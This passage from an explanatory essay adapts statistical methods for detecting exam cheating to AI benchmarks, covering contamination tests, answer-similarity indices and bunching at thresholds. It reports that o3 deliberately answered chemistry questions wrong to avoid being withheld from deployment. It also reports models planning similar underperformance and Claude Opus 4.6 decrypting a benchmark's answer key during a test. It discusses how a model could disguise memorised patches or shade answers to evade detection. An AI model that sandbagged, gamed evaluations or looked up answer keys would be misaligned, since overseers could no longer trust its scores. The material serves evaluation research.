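That is good evidence against a large leak but weaker evidence against a small one, because the score of a model with a true success rate of 80% typically varies by about 4 points between sets of 100 items. The new items may also have been slightly easier, which could hide some inflation. Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the system card's results because of concerns about contamination. This avoids publishing a misleading score, but it also means outsiders have no result to check.

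Matched questions are slow to write and stop being secure once they circulate. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private and held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked while they tested commercial models over the internet. As an alternative, they discuss writing each question as a small program that generates new numbers every time. This provides an endless supply of unseen items, but all versions of a question share the same underlying problem, so a model that has memorised the solution method could still do well. For software tasks, evaluators can instead check whether a model's SWE-bench patches resemble the reference solutions too closely.

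A comparison of old and new questions is as vulnerable to shading as the exam example. A model that recognised the public items and deliberately missed some of them would narrow the gap between its scores on the two sets. Current models probably have enough control over their answers to do this. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models items from well-known personality and values questionnaires, together with a target score for each item. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. The weakest of OpenAI's models in the study, GPT-4.1-nano, missed by 1.21.

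However, the models were following instructions, and hitting a target on one questionnaire item is easier than planning a believable pattern of errors across a whole benchmark.

### Traces of the benchmark's text

A model can answer a benchmark's questions wrongly even if it has memorized their text. Some tests therefore don't use the answers and instead look for signs that the text was in the model's training data.

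Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a model had trained on them. A public benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order, and for many benchmarks that order has no meaning. A language model can assign a probability to any piece of text. If it has never seen the file, it should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. If it has trained on the file, it may do so, because it has learned which question follows which.

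The simplest version of the test shuffles the items many times and counts how many shuffled files the model finds at least as probable as the original. If the original beats all 99 shuffled versions, the chance of that happening without contamination is 1 in 100. Stronger evidence requires many more shuffles, which soon becomes expensive. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into 50 consecutive blocks and shuffled the items within each one. For every block they calculated

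difference = log-probability in published order − average log-probability when shuffled

They then used a standard t-test to check whether the average difference across the blocks was above zero. This version can give very small probabilities without billions of shuffles. Unlike most other contamination tests, it also has a known false-positive rate, at least when there is enough data and the benchmark's order is arbitrary.

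To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, small even then, on Wikipedia text mixed with ten benchmark test sets. Most sets had about 1,000 items, and each was included between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected a set that appeared only twice. For one of the detected sets, an uncontaminated model would have had about a 2 in 100 billion chance of producing a result at least as strong. When they applied the test to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

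Deliberate wrong answers do not affect this test, but a developer could easily hide contamination from it by shuffling the items before training. Oren and colleagues designed it for accidental leaks and point out that a hidden, encrypted copy of a benchmark would be almost impossible to find even with full access to the model. The test can also miss some accidental leaks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, and these can reveal an answer without preserving the order of the file. The evaluator also needs the probabilities a model assigns to supplied text, which many commercial services do not provide.

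Partial-prompt completion tests whether a model can continue a question word for word when given only its beginning. The test needs only the model's ordinary output. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. Given the first 60% of each question, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Given the first 40%, it did so for 39.2%.

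In the same experiment, the model answered 63.8% of the questions correctly when the last fifth of each was missing. A model can guess some problems from their opening, but the end of a mathematics problem often contains a condition or the quantity to be found. Together with the exact completions, this result is strong evidence that the model had trained on many of the problems.

A few questions are so formulaic that a model could complete them without having seen them. An evaluator should therefore run the same test on similar problems published after the model's training ended, and use the completion rate on those as the baseline.

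Completion tests also work when a model deliberately answers questions wrong, as long as it continues the text normally. They are easier to evade than the order test in one respect, because the model can alter the output being measured. It could refuse to continue or change a few words, and a developer could train it not to recite. A high completion rate is therefore evidence that the model has seen the text, but a low rate could mean either that it hasn't or that it isn't reproducing what it has seen.

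### Benchmarks with a known maximum honest score

In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed designing benchmarks so that advance access can be detected. The publisher writes questions with more than one correct answer and randomly chooses which one to list in the answer key. For example, a question might ask for a prime number between 12 and 18, with a coin toss deciding whether the key lists 13 or 17. A model that has not seen the key can only guess which one was chosen, so if every question has two correct answers, even a model that can solve them all will average only 50%.

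On 400 such questions, the score of a perfect model without the key would vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A model that had memorised the key for a fifth of the questions and solved all the others would score about 60%, four standard deviations above the highest average possible without the key. This method requires no second test or estimate of difficulty, and it works however the model came across the key.

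The test's weakness is that it detects a leak only when the leak pushes the score past the maximum. A model that can solve 60% of the questions would score about 30% without a leak. Memorising the key for a fifth of the questions would raise its score to 44%, a large gain that is still below the maximum. A cheat who knows the maximum can also avoid detection by deliberately keeping the score below it.

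A publisher who has kept a record of the unlisted answers can run a more sensitive check. The weaker model in this example would give a correct answer, listed or unlisted, to about 272 of the 400 questions. Without a leak, about half of those answers, or 136, should match the key. Here 176 would match, nearly five standard deviations more than expected. The check works even if the model tends to choose the smaller number, because the coin toss was independent of the model's habits.

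The test also withstands the usual form of shading, in which the model deliberately gives some wrong answers. If it did so on 20 of the 80 questions whose key it had memorised, the excess would still be about 3.8 standard deviations. To avoid detection, it would have to give the unlisted correct answer on many other questions, and would lose most of the marks it had gained from the leak. However, publishers have to build the trap in from the start, and some subjects don't suit questions with several equally good answers.

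### Answers found during the test

All these methods assume that the leak happened before the test. Zimmermann and colleagues describe candidates who used hidden cameras to send questions to an outside expert during the exam and received the answers through earpieces. AI systems that can search the web could likewise look up answers during an evaluation.

Anthropic reported a case of this in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. The benchmark's answers are public only in encrypted form, which keeps readable copies out of training data. While searching for an answer, the model identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

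Encryption had protected the answer key from ordinary web scraping, but it could not stop a model that could write and run its own decryption program. Tests for memorized answers would not have detected this, because the answers did not need to be in the model's training data. New questions would reveal the problem only if their answers were kept somewhere the model could not reach.

The best evidence is the log of what the model did, which an evaluator can search for the benchmark's name, visits to sites that host copies of it, and code that decrypts a file. Even if the model answered a few questions wrong to make its score look ordinary, the download and the decryption would still be in the log. Blocking the sites that host copies also helps, although copies can turn up elsewhere.

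## Testing for answers that match another source too closely

Copied answers resemble their source, so investigators use an answer-similarity index to test whether two sets of answers match more closely than independent answers would. The source may be a neighbour's exam paper, a leaked answer key or, for an AI system, a reference solution in its training data.

### Why shared mistakes matter most

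Two good students will give many of the same right answers because they both know the subject, but they have much less reason to make the same mistakes. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of answering a four-option question correctly and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, so each wrong option has a chance of about 6.7%. A candidate who copies from a neighbour always gives the same answer as the neighbour. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate copied by 1/0.80, or 1.25, if the shared answer is right, and by 1/0.067, or about 15, if it is wrong.

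That factor of 15 holds only if the wrong options are equally tempting. If almost everyone who misses the question picks the same wrong option, an honest candidate has nearly a 20% chance of choosing it, and the factor drops to about 5. Error similarity analysis, an older index that counts only shared mistakes, doesn't adjust for how popular each wrong option is. A 1993 review cited in *Posts on psychometrics* criticised it for this, and also for ignoring shared right answers and the candidates' overall performance.

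### Wollack's ω

James Wollack's ω (omega) index, published in 1997, takes all three into account when comparing a suspected copier with a suspected source. The index is still in use. For example, *Detect Aberrant Behavior in Test Data* (Gorney, 2025) documents software that includes it.

The analyst first fits a nominal response model, a kind of item response theory that predicts which option a candidate will choose. For someone of ability θ, the chance of choosing option k is

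P(k) = exp(ζₖ + λₖθ) / (the sum of the same term over all the options)

Here ζₖ (zeta) reflects how popular the option is in general, and λₖ (lambda) reflects how its appeal changes with ability. The right answer normally has the highest λ, so strong candidates choose it more often than weak candidates do.

The analyst then estimates the suspect's ability and calculates, for each question, the chance p that an honest person of that ability would choose whatever the source chose. If the source picked a wrong option that only 10% of such people pick, p is 0.10. Adding up p over the whole test gives the expected number of matches, and adding up p(1 − p) gives the variance. The index is

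ω = (actual matches − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

For honest candidates, ω roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 3 should occur about once in 740 comparisons.

Copying from a stronger candidate can be harder to detect with this calculation, because the copied answers raise the suspect's estimated ability and make agreement with the source look less surprising. *An Algorithm to Improve Test Answer Copying Detection Using the Omega Statistic* (2017) tested a version of the calculation that leaves out suspicious answers when estimating ability. Detection improved most when the source was the stronger candidate and when the suspect had copied 20% or 30% of the answers.

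A simplified example, using only the questions that both candidates missed, shows how much depends on p. Suppose two candidates both miss the same 40 four-option questions and choose the same wrong option on 26 of them. If the wrong options are equally attractive, p is 1/3 for every question. The expected number of matches is 13.3, with a standard deviation of 2.98, so

z = (26 − 13.3) / 2.98 ≈ 4.2

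By an exact calculation, about one honest pair in 24,000 would match that often. Now suppose some wrong options are more tempting than others, so that honest candidates who both miss a question choose the same option half the time. The expected number of matches rises to 20 and z falls to 1.9. About one honest pair in 25 would then match at least 26 times, which leaves little evidence of copying.

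Even the first result would need careful interpretation in a large exam, because a thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs, and about 20 honest pairs would reach one-in-24,000 similarity by chance. Wollack reduced this problem by comparing only candidates who sat close enough to copy.

An investigator can also measure the honest match rate directly. In 1927 the psychologist Charles Bird counted the identical wrong answers in random pairs of papers from a 149-question test and found an average of four per pair. A supervisor had suspected four candidates because of their behaviour, and their papers had 17, 25, 28 and 31 such matches. Three of them confessed when they saw the figures.

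### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

When a teacher changes pupils' wrong answers to correct ones, the answer sheets in the class become more alike. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for this in Chicago's public schools. They used the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to every question on the city's annual reading and mathematics tests from 1993 to 2000. They could not examine the sheets for erasures, so they combined two kinds of statistical evidence.

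The first was a score gain that did not last. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class ranked 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next gets 1.81. If it instead makes an average gain the next year, as it might after a year with an excellent teacher, it gets only 1.15.

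The other evidence came from the answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to arise by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years. These blocks could include wrong answers, and many of the most unusual ones did. They also measured how strongly pupils' answers agreed across the whole test, and whether that agreement was concentrated on certain questions, as it would be if a teacher had changed only those. Finally, they checked whether pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right more often than others with the same total score. They ranked the classes on each of the four measures and added the squares of the ranks.

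Neither indicator is convincing alone. Some honest classes will always have extreme score swings, and some will have unusually similar answers because of what the teacher emphasised. But in honest classes the two should be largely unrelated. Among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the share with extreme score swings rose only slightly as the answers became more suspicious, but it rose steeply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the gentler trend to those classes and attributed the excess above it to cheating.

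This estimates how common cheating is without identifying which classes cheated. Depending on the cut-offs, the estimate was 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a year. Jacob and Levitt summarise this as at least 4–5% of classrooms.

Several checks support them. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the evidence of cheating vanished. A class flagged on exactly one other test was about ten times as likely to be flagged on a given test as a class flagged on no other tests. In simulations where a very good teacher helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, the method flagged the teacher only 2% of the time. The city later retested some classes under supervision, and the suspected gains disappeared.

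Combining the evidence is the most useful part for AI evaluators. A model's answers may resemble a reference solution without memorisation, and its score may jump because the model has improved. Memorisation becomes much more likely if both occur on the same benchmark and the score doesn't jump on fresh questions.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models that have never copied from each other still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

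At a match rate of 60%, we would expect the pair in the earlier example to share 24 of their 40 wrong answers, so their 26 matches would give a z of only 0.6. The match rate can be even higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, an honest pair would share about 35 of the 40, and 26 would be surprisingly few.

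Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even after controlling for shared developers and designs. One plausible reason is that strong models make few careless mistakes, so the questions they still miss tend to have an attractive wrong answer or an error in the answer key. The baseline rate of matching errors is therefore likely to be highest for the leading models, whose results matter most.

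Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), then the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Errors in the models' written answers had an average correlation of 0.25, which doubles the figure to 8%. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the errors had a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, so most of the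 overlap remained across families.

The sample of AI test-takers is already small, and shared errors also make it effectively smaller. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models, judging as a panel, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

AI benchmarks do have the advantage of length. Kim and colleagues found that two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. Even if the honest match rate for this pair were 90%, its standard deviation over that many questions would be about half a percentage point, and the observed rate would be about 18 standard deviations above that 90%.

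Independent work can't plausibly explain that, but a similarity index can't show how the two products are connected. They might use the same underlying model, or one might have trained on the other's answers. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. They also found 97% agreement between two Meta models, which is easy to explain because Meta built one of them on a closely related language model.

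### Memorised software fixes

One test for memorisation compares a model's answer with a known source, the reference solution. This works well for software tasks because a correct program can be written in many ways. SWE-bench and its variants use real problems from open-source projects, and the model has to write a patch, a code change that fixes the problem. The fix written by the project's own programmers, called the gold patch, is usually public.

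Some overlap with the gold patch is inevitable, just as two good students share right answers. If a bug is a missing check for an empty value, most competent fixes will add that check. Matches in the names of new helper functions or the wording of comments are more like shared wrong answers, because the problem usually doesn't determine them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a check based on this distinction. Anthropic had another Claude model compare every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the model being tested had memorised the gold patch. The comparing model looked for features such as distinctive comments and word-for-word code where other approaches were possible. Anthropic told it to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler program separately flagged long stretches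 of matching comments.

Anthropic then tried the whole range of cut-offs for how high a probability should count as memorisation. At each cut-off, it removed a problem for all the models if any attempt by any of them scored above the cut-off, then rescored the models on the remaining problems. At a cut-off of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of the problems in each of three benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

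| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

Even the smallest lead would therefore be about six points. Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that Anthropic says are not in any training data, so the gain passes a rough version of the Chicago test for gains that don't last. Together, these results are good evidence that most of the improvement over Opus 4.6 is real.

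Memorisation cannot be ruled out, because Anthropic found signs of it in all three benchmarks. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. As Anthropic put the flagged problems back, Mythos Preview's success rate stayed roughly level while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some hard problems that the older models could not solve.

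The auditor is also the weakest part of the check. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and gives no error rates for them. Trying every cut-off guards against choosing a bad one, but the auditor may still give a memorised patch a low probability of memorisation if the model has reworded it.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Two months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. To test for memorisation, it had given GPT-5 the gold patch and hidden tests for each problem, then 15 turns to draw the same details out of another model. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

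GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch from a fragment of one problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another problem word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the line numbers of its fix when given only the problem's ID.

These results do not show how many points memorisation added. Anthropic's check comes closer to measuring this because it examines the patches that earned the points. The two companies' conclusions could both be right because they are about different things. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain one model's improvement over another, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress in real software work.

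OpenAI also abandoned the benchmark because it found flawed problems, which raises a further doubt about the highest scores. Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct fixes would fail because they used another name.

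Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 of the 500 problems. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 flawed problems, it must have passed about 50 flawed ones. Opus 4.6 failed about 96 problems, so it could have failed all 82.

Those 50 passes are the ones most worth examining, because a solution that contains an unstated detail resembles a shared wrong answer in an exam. They don't prove memorisation, since a capable model may guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code, and "extremely difficult" problems become easier as models improve. An evaluator could ask several strong models that had never seen the project to solve the same problems, and count how often they chose the required name.

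### Recognising a model by its answers

High similarity can also be reassuring. A company might submit one model for evaluation and sell access to another, or change a model without saying so. An evaluator who has kept the original answers can check whether the model on sale still gives the same answers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this a response fingerprint. They sent 500 selected safety questions to each of 16 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies provide their models, and matched each endpoint to the model whose earlier answers most resembled the new ones. The method recovered 13 of 14 distinct identities.

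Testing for close matches works because models with the same overall ability still get different questions right and wrong. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so close in ability that a 40-question test could not separate them. Those 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 questions out of roughly 5,000, and none of the 8,911 pairs differed on fewer than 284.

The right baseline is how often a model's own results change when a benchmark is run again. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran one benchmark, endpoints' results changed on a median of 2.8% of questions. On another, where a small change in wording could change the automatic mark, the figure was 25%. Results that differed on 10% of questions would be suspicious on the first benchmark but normal on the second.

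This baseline kept two entries in the catalogue from being treated as different models. Their answers differed on 8.0–9.4% of questions, slightly less than each entry's own answers differed when resampled, so they were probably the same model under two names. In another case, an endpoint's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, when resampling suggested that about 2% was normal. Either the model or the way the company ran it had changed, but the answers alone could not show which.

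### How much a few altered answers help

A student who copies can try to hide it by changing some answers, but usually does not know which of the copied answers are wrong. Suppose the two candidates in the earlier example both got the other 60 questions right on a 100-question paper, and the copier changes ten answers at random. About six of those will have been right, so the copier loses nearly five marks after allowing for wrong answers that become right by chance, and z falls only from 4.2 to about 3.7. A copier who knew which answers were wrong could change four of the shared mistakes to different wrong options, which would lower z to 2.9 without losing any marks.

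Small-scale cheating often escapes detection even when it isn't disguised. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to test their detection method. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught only 4% of cases, because ordinary variation in test scores hid the gain. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught just under 60%. Scattering the corrections over different questions reduced these figures to 2% and 34%. When they changed six answers for every pupil, the method nearly always caught the cheating, even if the changes were scattered.

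A model that has memorised a patch can hide the copying more easily than the student can. It can rename variables, rewrite comments and rearrange the code and still pass the hidden tests, which check only what the program does. Current models can do this, and a disguised patch could get past the auditor at every cut-off. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a model did not memorise the answer, particularly if it had a reason to hide it.

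Disguising a fingerprint is harder, since a substitute model would have to reproduce another model's successes and failures on hundreds of questions. A company could avoid detection by sending the evaluator's questions to the original model and everyone else's to the substitute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they have not shown the method would detect a model trained to evade it.

Some traces of memorization in software patches are hard to remove. A model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can rewrite all the code around it, but the patch fails the test if the model changes the name.

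## Testing for scores placed just short of a threshold

Many results matter mainly for which side of a threshold they fall on. A pupil must reach the pass mark to graduate, while a developer may be allowed to release a model only if it scores below a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. Someone who tampers with such a result has little reason to move it further than necessary, so tampering tends to produce bunching, an excess of results just on the favourable side of the threshold with a gap on the other side.

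### Measuring the excess and the gap

Suppose 20,000 pupils take an exam with a pass mark of 65. An investigator counts how many pupils got each mark and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the marks around 65, where tampering may have distorted the counts. Extending the curve across the omitted marks gives the counts expected from honest marking.

Say the curve predicts 1,000 pupils on marks of 60 to 64 and 200 on exactly 65, but the real counts are 580 and 610. That leaves 420 pupils missing below the pass mark and 410 extra on it. Both numbers are noisy estimates of how many marks somebody raised, so the investigator averages them:

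raised marks = (missing below + extra at the threshold) / 2 = 415

About 42% of the pupils who should have narrowly failed therefore passed. Chance cannot explain the gap, since a count of 1,000 normally varies by about 32 (its square root).

If markers moved pupils from just below the line to just above it, the gap and the excess should be about equal. An excess without a matching gap needs another explanation. The estimate also depends on how the investigator fits the curve. Leaving out too few marks allows the tampered counts to distort the curve and hide part of the effect, while a curve that is too stiff makes honest irregularities look like tampering.

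### Teachers and the pass mark in New York

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Marks run from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65, and for most of the period studied, teachers at the pupil's own school graded the exams. The main analysis covers 1.6 million exam papers in core subjects from 2004 to 2010. It uses only each pupil's first attempt in a subject, so that retakes could not create a cluster of scores at the pass mark.

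Dee and colleagues used the grading rules to decide which marks to leave out of the curve. Schools had to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored 60 to 64, which gave teachers a chance to find another point in that range. In English, one more point on an essay typically raised the final mark by four, so a teacher trying to lift a paper from 63 to the cut-off would overshoot to 67. The researchers therefore looked for the excess mostly at the exact cut-off in mathematics and science, but up to a few marks above it in English and social studies.

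Teachers raised an estimated 44% of the papers that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all papers. Pupils are very unlikely to have produced the pattern, because only graders saw the charts that convert raw points into final marks.

Two later reforms provide stronger evidence of manipulation than the shape of the curve does. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the cut-offs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared. Neither reform would have changed what pupils knew in a way that removed only the spike at 65.

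Dee and colleagues found little sign that school ratings or teachers' pay explained the manipulation. They think many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. We can't infer that motive from the bunching alone, because it would have looked the same if the teachers had been paid for every pass.

### Sumo wrestlers on seven wins

Sometimes one competitor can reach a threshold only if another loses. Top-level sumo wrestlers fight 15 bouts in a tournament, and eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) calculated that the eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for a typical win. A wrestler with seven wins on the last day has far more to gain than an opponent who already has eight, so both can benefit if the opponent loses on purpose. The opponent's record is then the one deliberately lowered,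 from a possible nine wins to eight.

The expected results here can be calculated without fitting a curve. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. In tournaments from 1989 to 2000, which included about 32,000 bouts, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If rigging explains all of that excess, wrestlers rigged about half of these bouts, because an equal mix of certain wins and even contests gives a win rate of 75% rather than 50%.

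But a wrestler with more to gain may try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort would not produce. Wrestlers who won one of these crucial bouts won about 8 percentage points less often than expected the next time they met the same opponent, and then their results returned to normal, as would happen if they had repaid a favour. Wrestlers who lost a crucial bout showed no such dip. The advantage in crucial bouts also disappeared when the media were covering allegations of match-rigging, and when the opponent was in the running for a prize and so had a reason to win.

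In February 2011, text messages that Japanese police had seized while investigating illegal betting proved that wrestlers were arranging results. Hori and Iwamoto's *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* later repeated the analysis on 390,000 bouts from 1988 to 2012. The advantage of wrestlers who needed an eighth win had generally shrunk by more than half after 2000, and after the scandal it was no longer detectable. The wrestlers whom the sumo association punished had, on average, more suspicious records than the rest, so the statistical evidence was consistent with the messages. Hori and Iwamoto caution that their method cannot show whether rigging ended or became harder to detect.

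Their data show no bunching in the lower divisions, even though the fourth win matters most for a wrestler's ranking there. Most of those bouts pair wrestlers with identical records, so both need the win equally, and the wrestlers have little money to buy one. A valuable threshold therefore produces bunching only when somebody also has the means to move results across it.

### Hedge funds and rounded earnings

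In finance, a threshold can matter even without an official rule. Investors dislike losing months, so zero is an important threshold for hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) pooled monthly returns reported by many funds and found far more small gains than small losses. If funds reported honestly, the distribution of returns should be smooth around zero.

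The jump at zero was absent in the three months before an audit, and among funds whose holdings were easy to sell and therefore easy to value. This pattern fits flattering valuations better than skill at avoiding small losses, because an upcoming audit might limit managers' freedom to choose valuations but should not reduce their skill. The test examines returns at a single point, so it can detect tampering in funds whose records are much less smooth than Madoff's.

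Rounding creates another threshold. Companies report earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) in whole cents, so 12.4 cents becomes 12 and 12.5 becomes 13. In *Quadrophobia*, Grundfest and Malenko (2009) recalculated earnings per share to a tenth of a cent and counted how often each digit appeared in the first decimal place. Each digit should appear about a tenth of the time, but 4 appeared less often than that, as would happen if companies just short of rounding up raised their reported profit slightly.

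The absence of a 4 is no evidence against any particular company, since nine in ten honest results don't have one. Grundfest and Malenko could detect the pattern only because they had a very large number of reports.

### An innocent explanation for point-shaving statistics

Basketball shows how a pattern near a threshold can mislead. A strongly favoured team can shave points by deliberately winning by less than the bookmakers' spread. If the spread is 14 points and honest results are symmetrical around it, wins by 1 to 13 points should be about as common as wins by 15 to 27.

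In *Point Shaving*, Wolfers (2006) applied this test to 16 seasons of American college games. Among teams favoured by more than 12 points, too many won by less than the spread. Wolfers estimated that about 6% of these strong favourites were willing to shave points, and that about 1% of all games involved gambling-related corruption.

The estimate assumes symmetry, but *Point Shaving in College Basketball* (Bernhardt and Heston, 2010) showed that this assumption was wrong. The paper found the same lopsided results in games where point-shaving was unlikely, including games with no betting line. The probable cause is ordinary tactics, since a team that is well ahead can run down the clock to protect its lead, which makes very large wins rarer.

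Players do sometimes shave points, but Wolfers's test would probably have missed the college scheme that federal prosecutors took to court in 2026, because most of the bribed players were on underdog teams. When a bribed underdog lost heavily to a strong favourite, the fixed game was added to the range of wide winning margins that the test uses as its baseline for honest games.

The New York, sumo and hedge-fund studies are more convincing than the basketball study because their suspicious patterns faded along with the incentive or opportunity to manipulate results, while the basketball pattern remained even when there was nothing to gain from fixing games.

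### The chemistry test that o3 failed on purpose

The best-known case of an AI system aiming for a score below a threshold comes from a chemistry test of o3 in OpenAI and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During the test, o3 came across a note that the developers would not deploy models that did extremely well at chemistry. In its written reasoning, o3 concluded that it should deliberately fail some questions to avoid exceeding 50%. It wrote "let's answer exactly 4 correct, 6 wrong to show incompetent", and did so.

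Apollo had seen similar plans in an earlier mathematics test, which its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, described in an interview with Wiblin. Models discovered that the developers would remove their mathematical ability if they scored highly. Although nobody had given them a goal that called for underperforming, some then decided to get six of ten easy questions wrong, because that seemed a fairly realistic way to do it.

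The released version of o3 misbehaved in only 10.8% of its runs on this kind of test, according to OpenAI's March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. An earlier version, from late in its capability training, did so in 1.7%. The share of runs in which the model reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored rose from 23.5% in the earlier version to 54.5% in the released one. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming and warns that future models may do it without writing it down.

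Without the written reasoning, an evaluator would have seen only a score of 4 out of 10. Suppose the model could really answer 90% of such questions, and that its errors were independent. The chance of an honest score of 4 or lower would be

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. This comes to about 0.015%, or one in 6,800, so the evaluator could be fairly sure that something had gone wrong.

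But the test is meant to measure how capable the model is. A model that can answer 70% of the questions will score 4 out of 10 or lower about 5% of the time, and one that can answer 60% will do so about 17% of the time. For a model that can answer only 40%, 4 is the most likely score. An evaluator with no other information about the model's ability can learn nothing about sandbagging from this result.

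A single score just below 50% is unremarkable, and a longer test does not change that. If honest models' abilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about one in twenty would score between 45 and 49 on a 100-question test.

### How many results a bunching test needs

Investigators in New York and Japan had thousands of results near the threshold. Suppose an AI evaluator has scores from only 40 models, and that if every model were honest, 10% of the scores would fall just above the threshold and 10% just below it, or four on each side. If half of the models that belong just above the threshold deliberately score just below it, the evaluator will see two scores above and six below. But if every model were honest and each of those eight scores were equally likely to fall on either side, at least six would fall below the threshold 14% of the time, so even this much deliberate underperformance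 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting it at a 1% false-positive rate, the evaluator would need about 37 scores near the threshold, which would require nearly 190 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled about that many, 192, for ordinary safety benchmarks. If only one in ten of the models just above the threshold lowered their scores to just below it, the evaluator would need about 1,000 scores near the threshold, or 5,000 models. Closely related models would add less information than these figures assume.

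Repeated runs of a single model can partly replace a large group of models if the model deliberately lowers its score only some of the time. A model that normally scores 90% but aims for 4 out of 10 in 10.8% of its runs, the rate at which o3 misbehaved, would still average about 85%. A forecast with a median error of nearly five points could not reliably detect that drop. In 100 runs, however, about 11 would score 4 and almost none would score 5 or 6. An honest model of the same ability would need thousands of runs to produce one score that low.

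The average hides this second cluster of scores, so evaluators should look at the score from each run. A software fault could also create a low cluster, though it would probably be at or near zero. A model that deliberately lowers its score in every run will produce only one cluster, which looks like the scores of a mediocre model trying its best.

### Moving the threshold

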